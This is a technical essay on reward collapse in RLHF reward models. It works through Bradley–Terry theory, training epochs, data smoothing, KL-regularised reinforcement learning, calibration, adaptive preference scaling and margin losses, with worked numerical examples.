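*Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* includes a result for noisy comparisons in its 2023 version. It gives response i a true score θᵢ, and assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with these scores. The rewards r̂ maximise the expected objective within the range from 0 to 1, and U is increasing and strongly concave with constant μ. The rewards then keep the order of the true scores, and

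|r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ| ≤ 2√(U(1) × (1 + exp(θmax)) × |θᵢ − θⱼ|/μ),

where θmax is the largest absolute true score. Responses with close true scores therefore get close rewards, which a single ranking can't ensure.

The formula needs a small repair, because U(1) is negative for the log-sigmoid utility and the square root is then undefined. Comparing the best rewards with a list in which responses i and j share their average reward gives a bound without this problem:

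|r̂ᵢ − r̂ⱼ| ≤ √((U(1) − U(−1)) × |θᵢ − θⱼ|/μ).

Even so, the bound is very loose. For c = 4, it exceeds 1 whenever the true scores differ by more than about 0.07, so it rules out nothing in those cases. In the exact solution, a difference of 0.1 between the true scores produces a reward gap of 0.025, if the scores fit within the range.

All of this relies on the Bradley–Terry model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, lists two ways real preferences violate it. People's preferences can form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. People also differ, so an even split between two responses may mean that everyone is indifferent or that two groups have strong and opposite preferences. The survey cites a proof that pairwise comparisons alone, however many are collected, cannot identify such groups, and that rankings of at least three responses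 are needed.

Fitting a single label as if it were certain causes problems other than reward collapse, which Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) describe in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. If one response always wins, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite gap between the two rewards. A language model that maximises this reward never produces the losing response, however strong the penalty for drifting from its starting point. With little data, a mild preference can look like a certain one. Reward collapse results from the same mistake when rewards have limits, because the gap for every pair would be infinite but the limits reduce all the gaps to the same finite size.

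Zhu and colleagues illustrate the danger with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. A dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. The 1,000 comparisons give a good estimate of the difference in reward between the first two responses. In the single comparison, the first response beats the third with probability 0.73, and the fitted difference between them is infinite whichever wins. With probability 0.27, therefore, the model rates the third response infinitely better than the first, although its true reward is lower.

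### One or two passes through the data

A network is less likely to fit a label as if it were certain when it trains on that label only once. During the first pass, every pair is new, so each update improves, on average, the fit to all the labels that people might have given. That fit is best when the gaps between rewards match the proportions of people who prefer each response. From the second pass on, updates increasingly improve the fit to the particular labels in the dataset, and that fit is best when the gaps are as wide as possible.

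The two aims are the same if the labels contain no noise. In the length experiment, the longer response was always ranked higher, so even a single pass through the training data could push the rewards towards collapse.

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this problem early, when shuffling all their comparisons together made the reward model overfit in a single pass. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight comparisons, so one pass trains the network on it eight times. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into a single update. Lambert adds in his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), that averaging the loss over these pairs keeps prompts with many responses from dominating the objective.

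Even with this change, OpenAI trained its reward model for only one epoch, and others adopted the practice. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias in RLHF, describes training until accuracy on held-out pairs stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs. It also reports no significant fall in accuracy for some models trained for five epochs.

Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models' loss on held-out comparisons began to rise after one or two epochs. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the source of true preferences, had it label comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, and trained networks with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those comparisons.

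The two findings are compatible, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each gap, while loss also depends on its size. Suppose a model orders 75% of held-out pairs correctly and all its gaps are the same size. Its loss per pair is 0.56 with gaps of 1, 0.80 with gaps of 3, and 1.26 with gaps of 5. Rising loss with steady accuracy is therefore a sign that gaps have grown too wide, but it doesn't show that they have become equal, since a mixture of wide gaps would have a similar effect.

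Recent training recipes do not always stop at one epoch. Malik and colleagues call one epoch standard practice but found that a second can help. Of their 18 best models, one for each combination of base model and training data, eight had trained for two epochs. They also used 17 reward models to train a language model by reinforcement learning, and the extra epochs did not inherently harm the results. Two epochs is still far fewer than the ten in the StackExchange run, and these models trained on far more data.

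Liu and colleagues ran their early experiments for one epoch with 256 pairs per batch. For the final models, they raised the batch size to 10,240, which cut computation by about 35% without changing performance. At that size, one pass through 26 million pairs takes only about 2,500 updates.

However, their method of selecting data may have increased the pressure towards wide gaps. They started from public datasets and, in the large automatic stage, kept or corrected labels according to whether they matched the judgments of reward models and language models. This removes mistakes, and it improved benchmark scores, but it can also remove genuine disagreement. If 73% of people prefer one kind of answer, and a filter discards or reverses the other 27% of labels, the remaining data looks unanimous. A reward model could not learn from such data that the right gap is about 1, even if the amount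 of data were unlimited.

### Replacing labels with predictions

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's iterative data smoothing lets developers train for longer without treating every label as certain. Each comparison starts with a label y of 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. After each epoch, the method replaces the label with

(1 − β) × y + β × sigmoid(gap),

where the gap comes from the current reward model. In the experiments with language models, β was 0.7. If a comparison has a label of 1 and the model gives the winner a 60% chance of winning, the new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. This label has the same effect as 72% of people preferring the winner, so the best gap is about 0.9 instead of infinity.

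The method works because common comparisons affect the model more than rare ones. The gap for a pair that appears many times reaches the right size before the labels have changed much, while the label for a pair that appears once moves towards the model's initial prediction of one half before the gap has grown far. Zhu and colleagues found that held-out loss kept falling with this method after it had started rising under ordinary training. A language model trained on the smoothed rewards also kept improving, as judged by the 6-billion-parameter model, whereas one trained on ordinary rewards got worse after a few thousand steps.

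The theory supports the method less strongly than these results do. It guarantees accurate reward gaps only if the labels barely change during training, but a β of 0.7 moves them most of the way to the model's prediction in one epoch. If the labels for a pair disagree and training never stops, the equations lead to a gap of zero. The researchers also found that returning to the best checkpoint after each epoch helped, so they still needed to monitor held-out data when using smoothing.

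Nor does smoothing by itself make gaps differ between prompts. Suppose again that every reward is a free parameter and every pair has one label. In the continuous version of the method, the gap grows at a rate of κ × (y − sigmoid(gap)) and the label falls at a rate of β × (y − sigmoid(gap)). They stop changing when

sigmoid(gap) = 1 − (β/κ) × gap.

If κ is ten times β, this happens at a gap of about 1.6 and a label of about 0.84 for every pair in the dataset. Smoothing therefore makes the shared gap finite instead of infinite. If pairs with one label each have different gaps, the differences must come from the network's shared weights, which let it use what it learned from similar comparisons.

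### Saturation and calibration in released models

Three recent papers provide indirect evidence about reward gaps in practice, but none of them tests whether prompts share one reward distribution.

In *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) mention in passing that rewards often saturate near 0 or 1 after passing through a sigmoid, which is why they subtract the average score of the other response in the pair. This saturation is weak evidence of collapse. Training doesn't fix the overall level of a prompt's rewards, and a high level alone can bring every sigmoid output close to 1, regardless of the gaps between the rewards.

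Calibration is more closely related to the size of the gaps between rewards. A model is calibrated if, for example, the responses it gives an 80% chance of being best are best 80% of the time. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured this for released reward models on the four-response prompts in RewardBench 2. They turned each set of four rewards into probabilities, grouped similar probabilities, and compared each group's average with how often its responses were correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small error in mathematics or in following precise instructions can make an answer completely wrong, so a model's confidence there is a weaker guide to whether it is right.

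A collapsed model could still pass this test. Suppose a model gives the four responses to every prompt the same four rewards, spaced 2 apart. The top response then always has a probability of about 86%. If it is correct for that share of prompts, and responses at the other three ranks are also correct as often as their probabilities imply, the calibration error is zero even though the model has collapsed. Poor calibration may mean only that all the gaps are too wide by the same factor.

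The most relevant evidence comes from a part of RewardBench 2 called "Ties", which has 102 prompts with several equally correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Malik and colleagues give each model a single score based on whether it rates every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

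Equally spaced rewards would fail the second check. With seven correct colours, the best and worst correct answers would be six steps apart, but the worst correct answer would be only one step above the best incorrect one. Several ordinary reward models do well on Ties, so the gaps between their rewards must reflect more than rank. Malik and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model scored 88.3, and Liu and colleagues' best model scored 83.9.

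Scores also rose with size among the models Liu and colleagues built from the Qwen3 family, from 34.0 at 0.6 billion parameters to 48.7 at 1.7 billion, 67.4 at 4 billion and 72.9 at 8 billion. If memorising the training data made gaps uniform, larger models should show this more, because they can memorise more. But the score also falls when a model ranks wrong answers above right ones, which may be why the small models scored low.

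However, the Ties prompts are new to the models, while the collapse theorem is about prompts in the training data. A network could assign nearly the same reward gap to every training pair and still score answers to new prompts sensibly. Comparing histograms of the gaps on training pairs and new pairs after each epoch would show whether this happens.

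## What is lost when all prompts share one reward distribution?

A collapsed reward model can still rank every set of responses correctly, but the gaps between its rewards no longer reflect how much better one response is than another. The harm therefore depends on whether a developer uses the rewards only to rank responses or also to measure differences in quality.

### Picking the best of several responses

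Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the rewards. A language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. Changing the gaps between rewards while keeping their order doesn't change which response the user sees. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, note that for this use a reward model that orders every pair correctly is always optimal, however it spaces the rewards.

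Exact ties are an exception. With eight responses and the log-sigmoid utility at c = 4, the top two have equal rewards when fully fitted, so the choice between them is arbitrary. Under U(z) = z, the utility proposed for closed-ended prompts, the top four tie. If only three of the eight answers are right, a random choice among those four is wrong a quarter of the time. This is a small concern in practice because real networks rarely output exactly equal numbers.

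Pairwise accuracy also depends only on order, so a benchmark that reports nothing else can't detect collapse.

### Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty

Reinforcement learning does use the size of the gaps. To see how, fix one prompt and let p(y) be the probability that the starting language model writes response y, and q(y) the probability that the trained model does. The usual objective is the average reward minus β times a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

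the sum over y of q(y) × [r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y))].

The penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Xiao and colleagues, who credit the result to Rafailov and colleagues (2023), find the best q by rewriting r(y) as β log exp(r(y)/β), which turns the objective into

−β × the sum of q(y) log[q(y)/(p(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

Now define

q*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z,

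where Z is the number that makes these probabilities add up to 1. The objective becomes

β log Z − β × the sum of q(y) log(q(y)/q*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second contains the KL divergence between q and q*, which is never negative and is zero only when q = q*, so the best trained model is q*.

At the optimum, reinforcement learning with a drift penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

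A reward gap between two responses multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(gap/β). Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards does not affect this ratio. With β = 0.25, a gap of 0.3 multiplies the ratio by 3.3, a gap of 0.7 by 16, and a gap of 1 by 55. For rewards fitted with the log-sigmoid utility at c = 4, this value of β makes exp(gap/β) equal to the odds that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the higher-reward response being preferred.

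Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write each of four responses. The collapsed rewards are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for every prompt. For a factual question whose top two answers are right, suitable rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and 0. For four stories of nearly equal merit they might be 0.6, 0.55, 0.5 and 0.45. With β = 0.25, the trained model writes the responses with these probabilities:

| Rank | Collapsed rewards, either prompt | Suitable rewards, factual question | Suitable rewards, stories |
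|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 49% | 33% |
| 2 | 22% | 49% | 27% |
| 3 | 4% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% | 18% |

On the factual question, collapse leaves about 6% of the probability on wrong answers, compared with about 2% under suitable rewards. It also makes the model strongly prefer one right answer to the other, although they may differ only in wording. When only the first answer is right, collapse leaves about 28% of the probability on wrong answers, compared with 5% under rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0.

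On the stories, the user loses variety rather than merit. The top story's share rises from 33% to 72%, and the effective number of stories (the exponential of the entropy, which gives rare stories little weight) falls from 3.9 to 2.1. The average merit of what the model writes rises slightly, from 0.54 to 0.58. Since the four stories are nearly equal, another labeler might well have ranked a different one first.

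A developer can't fix both problems by adjusting β. Under the collapsed rewards, a β of about 0.18 brings the wrong answers down to 2% but raises the top story's share to 82%. Bringing that share back down to 33% takes a β of about 1.6, which leaves 39% of the probability on wrong answers. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues suggest that β might act as a calibration parameter for an imperfect reward model, since dividing the objective by β shows that it only rescales the rewards. Rescaling would help if every gap between rewards were too wide by the same factor, but collapse makes some gaps too wide and others too narrow.

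These figures assume that the reward model also gives the shared rewards to responses the language model writes during reinforcement learning. The collapse theorem doesn't guarantee this for responses outside the training data, though it did happen in the length experiment.

### Normalising rewards within a group

Many developers change the rewards before using them. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive results more likely and those with negative results less likely.

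Subtracting the mean removes the overall level of a prompt's rewards, which the ranking objective never determined. Dividing by the standard deviation removes their overall spread. Only the relative spacing of the rewards remains. The table shows the effect on groups of four:

| Rewards | After normalisation |
|---|---|
| Collapsed: 1, 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 1.31, 0.53, −0.53, −1.31 |
| Two right answers: 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
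| One right answer: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Similar stories: 0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

For the stories, the true rewards and the collapsed ones are almost the same after normalisation. A perfect reward model would give the stories nearly equal rewards, but dividing by the spread removes the information that they were close. A developer who normalises this way therefore loses little more on such prompts if the reward model has collapsed. Prompt-dependent utilities would also help little on these prompts, and they can't express near-equal merit anyway.

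On factual questions, normalisation can't correct the damage, because the error is in the relative spacing of the rewards. If two of the four answers are right, the collapsed rewards push the model towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones, though with unequal force. If only one is right, they also push the model towards the second-ranked answer, which is wrong.

Some methods don't divide by the spread. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), for example, only subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the prompt, so wide gaps still produce larger updates than narrow ones. With such a method, collapse also affects the stories.

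### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Even if two reward models order all responses identically, one can train a language model much faster than the other. Razin and colleagues trace the difference to reward variance, the variance of the rewards over the responses that the language model itself tends to write. When it is low, the objective is nearly flat around the starting model, and training has little slope to follow. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of the order of

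V^(−1/3),

where V is the reward variance of the starting model, averaged over the training prompts. Shrinking every gap to a tenth of its size divides V by 100 and so raises this lower bound by a factor of about 4.6.

Their experiments used a strong existing reward model in place of human judgment, treating its scores as the true reward, and trained five other reward models on preferences it labelled. They also made a seventh scorer by squeezing the first model's rewards closer together without changing their order. This scorer was therefore perfectly accurate, but its reward variance was only 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models. When they used each to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, the squeezed rewards raised the true reward more slowly than those of less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of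 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses.

The correlation is negative partly because the experiment included a perfectly accurate scorer with deliberately narrow gaps between its scores, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own reward but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

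For four equally likely responses, collapse gives every prompt a reward variance of 0.145, which isn't low. Suitable rewards would have a variance of 0.25 on the factual question and about 0.003 on the similar stories. Collapse therefore slows learning somewhat on the factual question and greatly speeds it up on the stories.

The effect on any one prompt may matter less than the effect on the balance between prompts. If a language model chooses among equally likely responses by a softmax (the function that turns its scores into probabilities), the strength of the initial update is proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards. Suitable rewards would make the update for the factual question about nine times as strong as the one for the stories. This is reasonable because choosing the wrong city matters more than choosing the second-best story. Collapsed rewards make the two updates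 equally strong. Dividing the rewards by the group's standard deviation has the same effect, even if the reward model has not collapsed.

The size of the reward gaps therefore matters most when the training method preserves it, training is short, and the dataset mixes prompts where the choice of response matters a lot with prompts where it hardly matters.

### Did collapse make GPT-4 overconfident?

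In a footnote to *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models*, Song and colleagues say they suspect that reward collapse is partly responsible for mode collapse and for GPT-4's loss of calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that the model's confidence in its answers closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after further training that included human feedback. Song and colleagues reason that a reward model which treats open-ended and closed-ended prompts alike can't help a language model learn when its answers should vary and when they shouldn't.

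They offer no test, and OpenAI has not published the reward gaps of GPT-4's reward model. But the weighting formula shows that the mechanism could work. Take a kind of question with two possible answers, where the starting model gives its favourite a probability of 60% and is right 60% of the time. Suppose the reward model knows no more than that and favours the same answer. If its gap is the right size, it also implies a preference of 60%. With β = 0.25 and c = 4, the trained model gives the answer a probability of

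(0.6 × 0.6)/(0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) = 69%.

If the reward model has collapsed and gives every pair a gap of 1, the result is 99%, even though the answer is still right only 60% of the time.

In the same example, confidence rose from 60% to 69% without reward collapse. The reward model was well fitted, but training counted the same evidence twice, once in the starting model and once in the reward. A smaller β makes this worse. Xiao and colleagues show that if rewards are the log odds of human preference, a β of 0.1 turns a 70% preference into a probability above 99%.

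Their main explanation for lost diversity is preference collapse, which can happen even when the reward model has no flaws. If the starting model gives one of two responses almost no probability, multiplying that probability by exp(reward/β) still leaves almost none, even if many people prefer that response. They sampled pairs of responses from versions of Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the starting model's preference within a pair was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was much more moderate. Response length is one likely reason, since the probability of a text falls roughly exponentially with its length.

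They also trained both models with a different penalty, designed to make the language model reproduce the reward model's preferences. For Llama-2-7B, the mismatch (KL divergence) between the language model and the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57, which supports their account of where the mismatch comes from. The penalty would not help with a collapsed reward model, because a language model should not reproduce that model's preferences.

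Preference collapse explains lost diversity better than it explains lost calibration. The starting model is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, so a penalty for drifting from it should help keep the trained model calibrated. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, nevertheless attribute overconfidence to preference collapse. They use the term more broadly, for any case in which a language model favours the preferred response more strongly than people do. They argue that this tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. Treating one labeler's choice as certain can cause both this broader kind of preference collapse and reward collapse, so the two explanations overlap.

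Several of the models in these later studies were trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), so they had no separate reward model that could collapse. DPO adjusts the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the pretrained model, one also fine-tuned on example answers, and one then trained with DPO as well. They asked each question 50 times and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. The DPO version was badly calibrated, and the other two were better.

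Their explanation starts from cross-entropy, the loss used in pretraining. It penalises a model more the less probability the model gave to the text that actually followed, so accurate probabilities minimise it. If a model is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence reduces the loss. Pretraining should find this easy improvement, as long as the model can learn to recognise such questions before it answers. Feedback training has no comparable incentive, because a model earns the most reward by always giving its best answer. In over 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered directly, and that models with further training were typically overconfident when they were miscalibrated.

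The results of Xiao, Hou and colleagues fit this explanation as well as their own. Their feedback-trained models had a calibration error of 14% to 20%, and further fine-tuning on questions with known answers reduced it to 2% to 7%. That fine-tuning again used cross-entropy, with an added penalty for miscalibration in some versions.

Mode collapse has rival explanations too. In Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, the cause is the practice of maximising average reward. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Under idealised training, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at a rate of

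pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

If two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the more common one gains on the other because it is more common. This happens only if some outcomes are worse, since all advantages are zero when all rewards are equal. The argument also assumes training without a drift penalty. With a penalty, the optimum derived above keeps equally rewarded responses in their original proportions. However, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this optimum is concentrated on few responses under common settings. A small β concentrates it whenever rewards differ at all, and equal rewards preserve whatever concentration the starting model had.

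Reward collapse may have added to GPT-4's overconfidence, but this evidence can be explained without it. A direct test would be to train the same language model twice, once with an early checkpoint of a reward model and once with a late one, and compare the calibration of the two results. The checkpoints should be matched for accuracy and average gap size.

### Choosing data across prompts

Some developers use a reward model to filter training data. They score a pool of responses to many prompts and keep, say, the best 30%. This requires comparing responses to different prompts, so the overall level of each prompt's rewards matters as well as the gaps between rewards within a prompt.

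Rewards between 0 and 1 from a fully collapsed model would be a poor basis for choosing which responses to keep across prompts. With four responses per prompt, selecting by reward would keep the top response to every prompt before the second-best response to any, even if all four answers to one question were wrong and all four to another were excellent.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski) compared reward models trained with and without a loss term for each prompt's average rating. It also included a third version with the averages shuffled between prompts. This control shows whether the benefit comes from the information in the averages or merely from having a second term in the loss.

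The improvement came from the information in the averages. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on correct averages selected responses rated 0.111 points higher, on the scale from 0 to 4, than those selected by the model trained on shuffled averages. At 0.6 billion parameters, the difference was 0.122 points. Both differences were positive for all five random seeds.

They then removed the prompt levels from six released reward models. They had other language models write twelve reference responses to each prompt and subtracted the average reward of these from every score for that prompt. The order of responses within each prompt stayed the same, but the average rating of the selected responses fell for all six models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. Responses selected using the original scores had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, and a random choice would have averaged 2.83, so the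 largest drop removed most of the benefit of using a reward model. Subtracting a prompt's mean discards information that is useful for comparing prompts, although it is harmless when reinforcement learning compares responses to one prompt.

Three of the six models were trained only on pairwise preferences, which leave each prompt's overall reward level undetermined, so it is a little surprising that their rewards contained this information at all. The network's shared weights presumably carried some information about absolute quality from one prompt to another.

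In this kind of selection, score levels mattered far more than the order of responses within each prompt. With the original scores, taking a better number of responses from each prompt, while keeping their order, could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfecting the order as well could have added only 0.04 to 0.06 more.

Prompt levels and the gaps within a prompt can go wrong independently. A model could give every prompt the same gaps and still place good sets of answers higher than bad ones, provided its rewards had room to shift. Another model could space the answers to each prompt perfectly but set the levels at random. Prompt-dependent utilities address only the gaps, while training on correct averages addresses only the levels. It is also unclear how much the language model trained on the selected data benefits from better selection. In a preliminary comparison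 of data filtered with and without the prompt levels, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski detected no difference after fine-tuning.

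## What other methods let reward gaps differ between prompts?

A single ranking doesn't show how much better one response is than another, so any method that gives prompts different reward gaps needs another source for that information. Prompt-dependent utilities use a label on the prompt. Other methods use the rest of the comparisons, extra labels on the responses, a reference response chosen after training, or a different kind of grader.

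### Learning a scale for every pair

Hong and colleagues, who criticised prompt-dependent utilities for needing labels, proposed a method that needs none. Adaptive preference scaling gives every pair its own scale τ, which training chooses along with the rewards. For a pair with reward gap g, the loss to minimise is

−τ log sigmoid(g/τ) + ρτ,

where τ must stay between a lower limit τ₀ and an upper limit τmax, and ρ is one constant for the whole dataset. With τ fixed at 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss plus a constant. A small τ makes a narrow gap sufficient, while a large τ keeps pushing until the gap is wide.

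The formula comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model against the worst case within some range. Here the worst case is a choice of probabilities for the pair's two possible outcomes, and their KL divergence from fifty-fifty can be at most ρ₀. The scale τ is the Lagrange multiplier for that limit, and ρ equals ρ₀ − log 2, so ρ is always above about −0.69.

How τ behaves follows from the derivative of the loss with respect to it, which simplifies to

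H(sigmoid(g/τ)) + ρ, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p).

H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome, which is 0.69 when both outcomes are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. If ρ were zero, the derivative would always be positive, and every τ would shrink to its lower limit. A negative ρ lets τ grow for pairs where the model is confident.

Training alternates between updating the scale τ and updating the network. For each pair, it computes the gap, starts from τ = 1, and takes a few Newton steps. Each step subtracts the first derivative divided by the second, then moves τ back inside its limits if necessary. The network is then updated with τ fixed. For a gap of 2 and ρ = −0.5, the steps take τ from 1 to 1.32, 1.43 and 1.44, where it settles. Hong and colleagues used three steps in their robotics experiments and five with language models, so the extra computation is negligible.

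Their main proposition describes the ideal case, in which the share p of people who prefer the first response is known. For any τ, the best gap is τ × log(p/(1 − p)). Substituting this into the expected loss leaves

τ × (H(p) + ρ),

a straight line in τ, so the best τ is always at one of its limits.

In the ideal case, adaptive preference scaling uses the smallest scale, τ₀, when H(p) is above −ρ and the largest, τmax, when it is below.

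With ρ = −0.5 and τ between 0.1 and 5, the switch happens at a preference of about 80%:

| Share who prefer the first response | H(p) | Best τ | Gap with adaptive scaling | Gap with the ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 79% | 0.51 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 1.32 |
| 81% | 0.49 | 5 | 7.25 | 1.45 |
| 95% | 0.20 | 5 | 14.7 | 2.94 |

The gap for a 95% preference is about 360 times the gap for a 60% preference, compared with 7 times under the ordinary loss. The jump between 79% and 81% is hard to justify because the preferences barely differ. A second version of the method avoids this jump by replacing ρτ with ρ₀τ² − τ log 2, which makes the best τ rise smoothly with agreement and removes the need for an upper limit. With ρ₀ = 0.1, the gaps for 79% and 81% are 1.19 and 1.50.

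### What happens with one label per pair

The proposition requires p, but most pairs in a dataset have only one label. With one label, the best τ depends only on the current gap. For ρ = −0.5, it is 0.1 for gaps up to 0.14, the gap divided by 1.39 for gaps between 0.14 and 6.9, and 5 for larger gaps.

Suppose the network fits every label with growing certainty and nothing limits the rewards. As a pair's gap grows, sigmoid(g/τ) approaches 1, H approaches 0, and the derivative approaches ρ, which is negative. A larger τ then lowers the loss, so every pair ends at τ = 5. All pairs then have the same log-sigmoid loss, stretched by a factor of 5, and nothing in the loss makes their gaps differ.

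Limits on the rewards don't help. Because the best τ depends only on the gap, choosing it for every pair amounts to applying one utility function to the whole dataset. That function is concave, and its slope stays at 0.2 for gaps from 0.14 to 6.9. With rewards between 0 and 1, a fully fitted network gives four ranked responses rewards of about 1, 0.96, 0.04 and 0 on every prompt, nearly the same as those from the utility z^0.8. With three responses, the constant slope lets the middle reward take any value from about 0.14 to 0.86, so prompts could differ there, but only arbitrarily.

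So adaptive scaling also leads to reward collapse under exact fitting with one label per pair. As with iterative data smoothing, any useful variation in reward gaps between prompts must come from the network's shared weights. Adaptive scaling can amplify differences between gaps that the network already produces.

The experiments suggest that this amplification happens. In one, Hong and colleagues trained on human comparisons of Reddit post summaries, a dataset that includes each labeler's confidence from 1 to 4. The average τ rose with the labelers' confidence, even though the training never used the confidence scores. About 40% of the scales reached the upper limit.

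### Results in robotics and language

Hong and colleagues trained simulated robots on three movement tasks. They used each task's true reward to label the comparisons, then measured the total true reward the robot earned (the return). The table shows the best return for each loss under two ways of choosing the training settings.

| Task | Chosen by return: ordinary loss | Chosen by return: adaptive | Chosen by accuracy: ordinary loss | Chosen by accuracy: adaptive |
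|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,724 | 2,875 | 2,621 | 2,865 |
| Ant | 2,918 | 3,177 | 2,751 | 3,009 |
| Hopper | 1,325 | 1,692 | 745 | 1,135 |

When settings were chosen by return, the two kinds of reward model were within one percentage point of each other in how accurately they ordered pairs. The higher returns therefore probably came from the reward gaps. The original reward-collapse experiments lack this kind of evidence. The right-hand columns matter in practice because developers often pick a reward model by its accuracy, before they know how well it works in training.

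Two details weaken the comparison. First, the adaptive method has extra settings, and the researchers tried up to six combinations of them for each setting of the ordinary loss, so it had more chances to produce a good run. Second, the best returns on Ant and Hopper came with τmax = 1, which meant the scale could not exceed that of the ordinary loss. On those tasks, the gain therefore seems to come from less pressure to separate similar behaviour rather than from wider gaps for clear preferences.

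For language tasks, they used the adaptive loss in DPO and trained Llama-2 7B to summarise posts and to answer users. Claude 2 compared the outputs with those of the model before preference training. The adaptive version won more often than ordinary DPO and two other methods on both tasks, with similar accuracy on held-out preferences. For the smooth version on dialogue, the win rate rose from 53.4% to 56.0%. The test had only 800 prompts, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

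### Asking how strong the preference is

The most direct remedy is to ask labelers how much better the preferred response is and use the answer in training. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023 with a margin loss,

−log sigmoid(gap − m),

where m is larger for stronger preferences. A pair with m = 3 needs a gap 2 wider than a pair with m = 1 to reach the same loss.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared this with a "scaled" loss that multiplies instead of subtracting:

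−m log sigmoid(gap).

It has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times in the data and a "slightly better" pair once.

Both losses keep some variation under exact fitting if rewards have no limits. Take the simplified model in which every reward is a free parameter and each prompt has one pair. After t gradient steps of size η, the gap is approximately

m + log(2ηt) under the margin loss, and log(2ηmt) under the scaled loss.

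The reward gap for a "much better" pair (m = 3) therefore stays larger than the gap for a "slightly better" pair (m = 1), by 2 under the margin loss and by log 3, or about 1.1, under the scaled loss. As both gaps keep growing, this difference becomes a smaller fraction of each. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, every pair ends with a gap of 1, so the strength labels have no effect on the final rewards.

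Longer rankings leave more room for reward gaps to differ between prompts. Suppose two of four answers about New Zealand's capital are right, and the labeler marks every right answer as much better than every wrong one, and one answer in each of the other two pairs as slightly better. With the log-sigmoid utility at c = 4, the scaled loss gives rewards of about 1, 0.82, 0.18 and 0, closer to the ideal than the usual 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0. But for four stories where every preference is slight, all six pairs have the same weight, so the rewards are still 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0. Neither loss penalises a correctly ordered pair for having too wide a gap, so neither can represent responses as nearly equal.

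To test the losses, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had three to five people judge most pairs of responses, on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and from a version already trained on ratings, and scored them on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2:

| Loss | Starting from the instruct model | Starting from the rating model |
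|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

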